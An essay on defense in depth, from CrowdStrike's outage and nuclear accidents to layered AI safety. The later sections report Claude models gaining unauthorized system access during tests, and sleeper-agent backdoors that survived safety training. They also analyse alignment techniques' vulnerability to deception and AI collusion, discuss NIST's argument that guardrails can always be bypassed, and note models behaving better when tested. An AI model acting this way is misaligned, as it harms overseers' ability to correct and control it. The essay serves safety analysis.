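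CrowdStrike had several layers of checking, but the validator and the rule's definition used the same wrong number. Certification for Windows included fuzzing, but only with the rules that existed at the time. The company has since added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. It now also tests each new rule in the software that will run it and releases rules in stages. If it had started with 1 percent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

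Proofs, decentralized design and red-teaming could each have helped here. A proof that the software never reads outside its lists would have covered every possible rule. Fuzzing with varied rules would probably have found the crash quickly, since any specific value in the last position could trigger it. Least authority would have limited the damage, and Microsoft has adopted a version of it. RCPmag (2025) reports that Microsoft planned a preview of a platform that lets security products run outside the kernel. CrowdStrike supports the change but says a robust product still needs some kernel access.

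Nobody knows how much damage the software prevented by stopping attacks, so the accident does not prove that customers would have been safer without it.

Urgent patches can also do harm. In November 2026, the NSA's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who attributed the disruption to patches for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, and organizations were hurrying to fix them. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", but CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for Clayton's explanation.

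Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had outages that month. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). The FAA's head traced its outage to a badly installed router and a flawed fiber-optic line (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026).

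### When people rely on the other layers

After the attacks of September 2001, many people wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards could make the sites less secure.

Every new guard is another person who might be disloyal. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. As an invented example, suppose that one guard in a thousand would help a thief, and that one such guard is enough for a theft. The risk of theft by insiders is then about 1 percent with ten guards, 2 percent with twenty and 3 percent with thirty. If the risk from outsiders falls from 4 percent to 2 and then to 1.5, the total risk falls from about 5 percent to 4, then rises to 4.5, so the last ten guards do more harm than good.

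People also work less carefully when they expect someone else to catch their mistakes. If two inspectors each catch 90 percent of faults and miss them independently, only 1 percent get past both. If each relaxes and catches 70 percent, 9 percent get through, barely fewer than the 10 percent one careful inspector would miss. If each catches less than about 68 percent, the pair misses more than that inspector would alone.

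Finally, an organization may take bigger risks because it believes it has a backup. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber rings, so the second would seal if the first failed. By 1982, NASA had formally stopped counting the second ring as a reliable backup, because pressure could bend the joint and open a gap. The night before the Challenger launch in 1986, the rockets' manufacturer still gave the second ring as a reason to launch in unusually cold weather. The cold had stiffened both rings, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch.

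Sagan is right that these effects can occur, but their size has to be measured in each case. For example, economists have long suspected that safer cars encourage careless driving. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested this in 2003 with data on US seat-belt laws. They found that the laws saved lives, and saw no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless. Guards who share a quiet night shift may behave differently from drivers.

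### Whether complexity makes accidents inevitable

Sagan built on the work of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads quickly and there is little slack for stopping it. A university is complex, but there is usually time to fix a mistake. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. Perrow rated nuclear plants high on both complexity and coupling.

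His main example was Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Misled by other instruments too, they reduced the flow of emergency cooling water.

On this view, an extra layer may make things worse because it adds parts that can interact. Designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added metal plates at a late stage to make a meltdown less dangerous. In 1966 one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

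Perrow also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems, because their complexity calls for people on the spot who can use their own judgment, while their tight coupling calls for central control and strict procedures. This is a problem for decentralized design, because operators who share control may not have time to agree.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied with examples of dangerous organizations that rarely have accidents. They found that on US aircraft carriers, several people watch each landing and even junior sailors can call it off. Authority usually follows rank, but when something goes wrong it moves to whoever knows most. In one often-repeated story, a sailor reported losing a tool on deck. The ship's aircraft landed elsewhere while the crew searched, and the commander later praised the sailor in public. These habits answer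 Sagan's worry about shirking well, since each person has both the power and a reason to speak up.

But the Berkeley group chose organizations with good records, so their work can't show how often other organizations with the same habits have accidents. A carrier in peacetime can also stop flying when conditions are bad, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat.

Sagan had tested both theories in an earlier book on American nuclear weapons, *The Limits of Safety* (1993). There had never been an accidental nuclear explosion, which seems to favor the Berkeley group, but he found many close calls. In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland. It had been circling to watch an early-warning radar there, as a backup in case communications failed. If it had crashed into the radar, or if a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, commanders could have mistaken the accident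 for the start of a Soviet attack.

Both theories are hard to refute. A follower of Perrow can attribute a long run without accidents to luck, and a follower of the Berkeley group can blame any accident on bad habits. Perrow's theory still gives useful advice, which is to prefer simple layers with few connections to the rest of the system.

Nuclear regulators have responded to accidents by trying to separate the layers. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged more than 1,600 cables. Safety systems that were supposed to back one another up had cables running close together, so the fire disabled several of the systems. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued rules to keep one fire from destroying every means of shutting a reactor down safely. Regulators can later weaken such rules by allowing exceptions.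 The NRC allowed Indian Point, a plant north of New York City, to protect some cables with insulation that lasts 24 minutes instead of the required hour.

After Fukushima, the NRC required plants to have portable pumps and generators that would survive an extreme flood or earthquake. Japan's new rules, in force since 2013, aim to prevent a single cause from disabling all safety functions. The IAEA says defense in depth "remains valid" but needs more independence and diversity at every level. That endorsement was predictable because the IAEA exists partly to promote nuclear power, though its report is frank about the failures. The revisions are sensible, but they mostly address hazards that had already caused an accident.

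### When another layer is not worth having

The costs and benefits of a new layer fit into one inequality. Let p be the yearly chance of a disaster with the existing layers, L the loss it would cause, and s the share of such disasters that the new layer would stop. The layer costs c a year, and with probability h it causes an accident of its own, with a loss of H. It is worth adding if

p × s × L > c + h × H

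Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000, L is $1 billion and s is 50 percent. The layer then prevents an average loss of $500,000 a year. If it costs $200,000 a year to run and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $20 million accident, its total cost is $400,000, so it is just worth having.

A layer can fail this test for several reasons:

- **Shared causes.** If half of the disasters that the layer would have stopped also disable it, s falls to 25 percent and the benefit to $250,000. Bybit's signers had this problem, since they all relied on one interface.
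- **Cost.** The money might do more good elsewhere. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, suggests that faster vaccine testing may have been better value early in the Covid pandemic than many layers of other precautions.
- **Complexity.** More parts are harder to understand and can interfere with one another, which raises h.
- **Attack surface.** An attacker can use the new layer as a way in. In 2016 Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, showed that an emailed file could take over a Windows computer through its Symantec antivirus software, even if nobody opened the file.
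- **False confidence.** If people become careless and p rises by a fifth, the layer in the example only breaks even. In Japan, the belief that a major nuclear accident was "simply unthinkable" went largely unchallenged, as Dalton (2015), in *Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report*, relates.

OscarD adds that a very capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so one highly secure layer would be better. The commenter zeshen objects that safety engineers don't choose between strong barriers and multiple barriers. They add barriers because even a very good one might fail, and never as an excuse for weaker ones. That is good practice where the budget allows it, but OscarD replies that resources are limited and builders do have to choose. A small, formally verified monitor is a good candidate for the strong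 layer.

Nobody knows most of these numbers well, and h is particularly easy to forget. CrowdStrike's customers had presumably compared the software's price with the attacks it might stop, but few can have planned for the possibility that it would shut down their computers.

### The accidents that layers prevented

Investigators write long reports about disasters but little or nothing about ordinary days. Suppose that layers face 1,000 serious threats and stop 990, and that eight of the ten resulting disasters have a common cause. Someone who reads only the accident reports will conclude that layers fail together 80 percent of the time, when they actually do so for 0.8 percent of threats.

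The same tsunami hit Fukushima Daini, a plant about 12 kilometers south of Fukushima Daiichi. It flooded pumps and generators there too, but the wave was lower and one line to the grid had survived. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* describes how workers restored power with new cables and replaced ruined pump motors with ones from a factory and another plant. All four reactors shut down safely.

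Records of near misses can supply some of the missing cases. Since 1979, the NRC has reviewed equipment failures and other abnormal events at US reactors to estimate how close each came to damaging the core. These records still leave out threats that a layer stopped so early that nobody noticed them. They also depend on staff reporting problems, which staff have less reason to do if they expect punishment.

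## Failure-mode analyses of layered safety for AI models

A large AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of numbers set automatically during training. Nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code, so developers can't be sure how the model will behave in a new situation. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". This lack of a reliable method is the main reason AI companies now invoke defense in depth.

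### The layers that developers name

OpenAI lists defense in depth as a core principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on its technical approach to safety describes two lines of defense against misalignment, in which a model has goals or habits its developers did not intend. The first is to train the model to behave well, and the second is to monitor it and restrict its access in case the training fails.

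Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists more specific layers. The company assesses its models for signs of misalignment, and automated monitors review the models' past actions inside the company. Sandboxes (isolated computing environments) confine the models, and classifiers block some of their actions. Code changes go through review, and further security measures protect the model's weights (its learned parameters).

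A safety layer can stop working without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, makes checking the monitors a separate task from monitoring the models. It also advises developers to verify and strengthen containment after an incident before letting AI agents resume work.

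Several layers can also be missing at once. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the setup of an outside test environment let them reach the internet. Their training should still have stopped them, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. No single flaw defeated all three layers, but testing a model's most dangerous abilities often means removing one, which leaves fewer to prevent harm if another fails.

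### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that AI developers who rely on defense in depth need to know which of their safety techniques fail under the same conditions. Their paper, which appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, examines seven ways of making a model behave well:

- **Human feedback.** People rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely.
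- **AI feedback.** Another AI model does the rating, following principles that people wrote.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization.** A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model learns what the supervisor meant and not the supervisor's mistakes.
- **Debate.** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person picks the winner.
- **Iterated amplification.** A person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI assistants. Training then builds the combined skill into the assistants, and the process repeats.
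- **Representation engineering.** Researchers find patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them.
- **Scientist AI.** This is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai compare these with seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

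1. Safety costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't pay for it.
2. AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
3. A model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
4. AI systems collude against the people overseeing them.
5. Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.
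6. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. Good behavior learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

For each pairing of a safety technique and a failure condition, the analysis covers whether the technique depends on the condition being absent. Human feedback, for instance, stops working once a model makes claims people can't check, but it is safe from collusion between AI systems because people do the rating. AI feedback may cope with harder material, but the model giving the ratings could collude with the model receiving them. Debate helps a human judge by having each side expose the other's errors, but beyond some level of ability people may not be able to follow the argument, just as gorillas couldn't judge a debate between people.

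The table gives their verdicts, where "yes" means that a technique is prone to the failure.

| Technique | Cost | Ability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Poor carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
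| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models, but all three are prone to five of the same failures. The two besides human feedback are also prone to collusion. Judging by the table, a developer who used all three would be protected against no more failures than one who used human feedback alone.

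Debate and representation engineering are a better pair, because the only failure they clearly share is that they may generalize poorly to new situations. Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but both are expensive. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better able to develop them because they face less commercial pressure.

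Cost is a different kind of failure from the rest because a cheap technique can't make up for an expensive one that nobody installs, and adding layers raises the total cost. Some techniques may also not fit in the same system. Debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its good behavior together, whereas companies usually build the abilities first and adjust the behavior afterward.

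These verdicts are the expert judgment of two researchers, who reasoned from the literature and call the result highly exploratory and uncertain. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent in places. The text treats growing ability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, while the table marks this as unclear. The text also describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither.

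A "yes" in the table also covers a wide range of risk levels. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model learns early to deceive. If two techniques each fail against such a model 30 percent of the time, independently, both will fail in 0.9 percent of all cases. If each fails 90 percent of the time, both will fail in 8.1 percent. Both pairs would get the same entries.

There is some experimental evidence that different safety methods can fail together. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to misbehave whenever its prompt contained a trigger. Human feedback, examples of good behavior and training against adversarial prompts did not reliably remove the misbehavior, even in combination. The experiment does not show how often a model would develop such misbehavior by accident.

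Most importantly, Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety testing and other measures for limiting the harm a misaligned model can do. These make up much of Anthropic's list. So the paper gives good reason to doubt that several kinds of training amount to several layers, but it can't show whether training and monitoring amount to separate layers.

### An adversary who chooses the conditions

Some readers object that reactor safety is the wrong analogy for AI. Unlike a faulty pump, an intelligent adversary can deliberately create conditions that defeat several safeguards at once, even if those conditions would rarely coincide by chance. The adversary could be a person trying to misuse the model, or the model itself.

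This is a serious objection to any calculation that treats an attack as a random event. But most of the techniques in the table are meant to prevent a model from becoming an adversary. While a model has no hidden goals, the techniques would fail together only by accident, so it matters a great deal whether a single training accident could defeat them all. This argument is weaker if deception appears early, because the model could then work against the rest of its training.

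Shared weaknesses still matter when there is an adversary, because they determine how many different tricks it needs. Suppose that it must get past three safeguards, that any trick has a 20 percent chance of working, and that a failed attempt alerts people who then shut it out. If one trick works on all three safeguards, the adversary succeeds 20 percent of the time. If it needs a separate trick for each, it succeeds 0.8 percent of the time. But if failures go unnoticed, it can keep trying until it beats each safeguard in turn, which takes only about fifteen attempts on average. Safeguards with different weaknesses therefore help against an adversary mainly when someone notices failed attempts and responds.

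### Proofs about a neural network

Researchers can prove limits on the outputs of small networks. For example, an artificial neuron might compute 2a − b and output the result, or zero if the result is negative. If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output must be between 0.5 (2 × 0.4 − 0.3) and 1.1 (2 × 0.6 − 0.1). Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits on the whole network's output for every input in the range.

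But the limits get looser. If a later neuron subtracts that output from an exact copy of it, the result is always zero, but the method only shows that it lies between −0.6 and 0.6. More exact methods take much more computing. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons each. The largest language models are many millions of times bigger.

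Nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, which is another obstacle to proving a chatbot safe, and more computing power would not remove it. AI models can now write long proofs about ordinary software, but a proof about a chatbot would still need a specification of what it must never say.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (May 2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a way around some of these problems. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule harm out.

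An electricity grid shows one way this could work:

1. An AI model proposes a plan for switching power lines on and off.
2. The world model, made of equations for the grid, predicts the current in each line.
3. The specification requires every line to stay below its safe limit.
4. The verifier looks for a proof that the plan meets this requirement at every level of demand the world model allows. If it finds none, a simpler controller takes over.

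The proof in this example is about the plan, so nobody has to understand the neural network that produced it. Even if the network were trying to cause a blackout, a plan that overloads a line would have no valid proof.

Formal verification is most convincing for tasks where engineers have good equations and can say exactly what they want. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most don't meet these conditions. To prove that a DNA sequence will never harm anyone, for example, a verifier would need a model of human biology far beyond anything that exists, along with measurements nobody can make. Dung and Mai add that a formal definition of safety could be too narrow and so allow a catastrophe, and that a provably safe system might perform too poorly for anyone to use.

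Another criticism comes from the theory of computation. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a classic theorem to argue that no procedure can decide, for every possible general AI, whether it has a given safety property. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem, is true. Watching the program run could reveal a violation but could never prove that the program is safe.

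A theorem shows that no fixed set of machine-checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. A time limit makes safety decidable, but for some programs a checker that is always right needs nearly the whole limit to decide. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, these difficult cases were rare unless someone built them on purpose.

The theorem does not rule out guaranteed safe AI, because a gatekeeper doesn't have to approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can still be useful if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. The program with the safe can be left off the list. This approach makes the gatekeeper less useful, because it will reject some harmless programs.

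Since 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put £59 million into a program on the idea, led by Dalrymple. In 2025 Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI, which could also act as a guardrail for other systems. Progress has been uneven. Proof writing has advanced the most, thanks to AI, while world models and specifications for open-ended tasks, such as running a company's computer systems or advising a scientist, remain the hard part.

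### Proofs about the software around the model

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by proving properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as its sandbox, the program that handles its requests, or the kernel underneath. seL4 would isolate a neural network the same way it isolated the Little Bird's camera software.

Such proofs protect against more attacks than their specifications mention. Suppose a small program lets an AI agent look up customer records, and someone proves that it never returns more than one record per request. The specification has no rule about hackers, but a hacker who could run his own code inside the program could make it return two records, so the proof rules out that attack too. Almost any proved requirement rules out a complete takeover for the same reason, as long as the proof's assumptions about the machine hold.

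Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Secure Formal Raising*, apply this approach to the environment in which a model develops. They prove six security rules about who may change policies, who may authorize actions and where confidential data may go. They also checked every possible state of a small implementation, up to a fixed limit. The implementation obeyed the rules, but the search exposed a gap the rules had not covered: a component with many permissions could be tricked into using a tool for someone who had fewer. Tracking where each request came from closed the gap.

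Neither the proof nor the search makes the model itself trustworthy. An agent allowed to send email can send a cruel or fraudulent message without breaking any permission rule. The incidents in Anthropic's security tests show another limit, because a proof about the sandbox software would not have helped unless it also covered how someone had configured the sandbox.

### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

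Red-teaming is easier to apply to a neural network, since attackers only need to try inputs and see what comes out. On June 9, 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof that bears on how long the results stay useful. Its author, Apostol Vassilev, is a senior scientist there. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers guardrails, the filters and other rules that stop a model from responding to unacceptable prompts. He adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

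1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because it is always possible to make one longer.
2. Pick a large number n. Only finitely many computer programs are n binary digits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many unacceptable prompts, it is true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than n digits.
3. Suppose the guardrails could verify a proof of this for some prompt. A program could then try all prompts and all proofs, shortest first, until the guardrails accepted one, and output that prompt.
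4. This program would be short. It has to contain the number n, but a million, for example, takes only 20 binary digits to write, and the rest of the program stays the same length however large n is.
5. For a large enough n, a program shorter than n digits would therefore output a prompt that no program of that length can output. This is a contradiction, so the guardrails can't verify any such proof, even though infinitely many of the statements are true.

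The argument shows that any fixed checker leaves some truths about unacceptable prompts unverified. NIST draws the stronger conclusion that some prompt will always get a model to disregard its rules. That doesn't follow from these steps alone, because the unverifiable truths are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about program length. For example, nobody could get past a fixed rule that blocked every prompt, though it would make the model useless.

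Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case, but his practical argument is more persuasive. All the resources on Earth would not be enough to test every possible prompt.

NIST's conclusion is probably right for practical reasons. Filters must interpret human language, which is endlessly ambiguous, and refusing every doubtful request would annoy honest users. Vassilev also cites tests in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

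The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search harder. New rules can stop prompts that worked against the old ones. NIST therefore recommends that red teams search constantly for new attacks, that developers update the guardrails against each one found, and that organizations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

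This works better against attackers who want to make money. If a working prompt costs $50,000 to find and would earn a fraudster $10,000, he has no reason to look for one. But if ten companies' models share the same weakness, one prompt could earn him $100,000. A government or a terrorist group may not care about profit, so the third recommendation matters most for the worst kinds of misuse.

Red-teaming is also difficult because a model may realize it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. If either is true, a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the red team's skill would suggest.

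### AI systems that check one another

Decentralized design appears in AI safety mainly as the idea that many AI systems could check one another. AI agents can read everything that thousands of other agents write, which people can't do. If each agent has narrow permissions and some of the checkers are honest, a misbehaving agent would need help from others to do serious damage. Debate between AI systems also has some theoretical support, since researchers have proved that under idealized assumptions an honest debater can win even against a much stronger opponent. Peterson and colleagues' political model, in which branches of government restrain one another, is based on a similar hope.

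The main objection is that the branches may fail in the same ways. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and the experiments on error overlap found that they often make the same mistakes. AI feedback works even when the model that gives the ratings and the one that receives them start as copies, but the two can then easily share a flaw. Voting among copies of one model would not help if they all respond to a situation in the same bad way.

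Collusion is a separate danger from shared mistakes, because colluding models would know about a flaw and hide it, whereas models that share a blind spot may both miss it. In Dung and Mai's table, the three techniques marked as prone to collusion all use AI systems to supervise or judge AI systems. Replacing a human judge with a model therefore removes the limits of human knowledge but adds a risk of collusion.

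Developers can reduce both dangers by using a checker that differs from the model it checks. One proposal is to have a trusted, weaker model review code from an untrusted, stronger one. The weaker model is less likely to collude, but it may fail to understand the code. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that AI feedback works when the evaluator is much weaker than the model it evaluates. Fixed rules, sealed logs and occasional checks by people are less flexible than a second model, but less likely to share the flaws of the model being checked.

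### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in the previous report. Part of its argument is that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. These sources are varied but not fully independent, because a model that hid its goals well could mislead anyone studying its behavior. If such misalignment did exist, the report rates harm from it as only "somewhat likely" to be prevented.

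Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

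Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. The review is more credible because a company that wanted flattery would probably not have approved it.

METR's reasoning matters for defense in depth because limited ability is the one protection that AI companies are working hard to remove. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 30 percent chance of being misaligned, and a 50 percent chance that its safeguards would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.15 percent. If the next model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises a hundredfold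 to 15 percent.

By autumn, the models' limited ability had already begun to look like a weaker protection. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR had much more access to private data for this review. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
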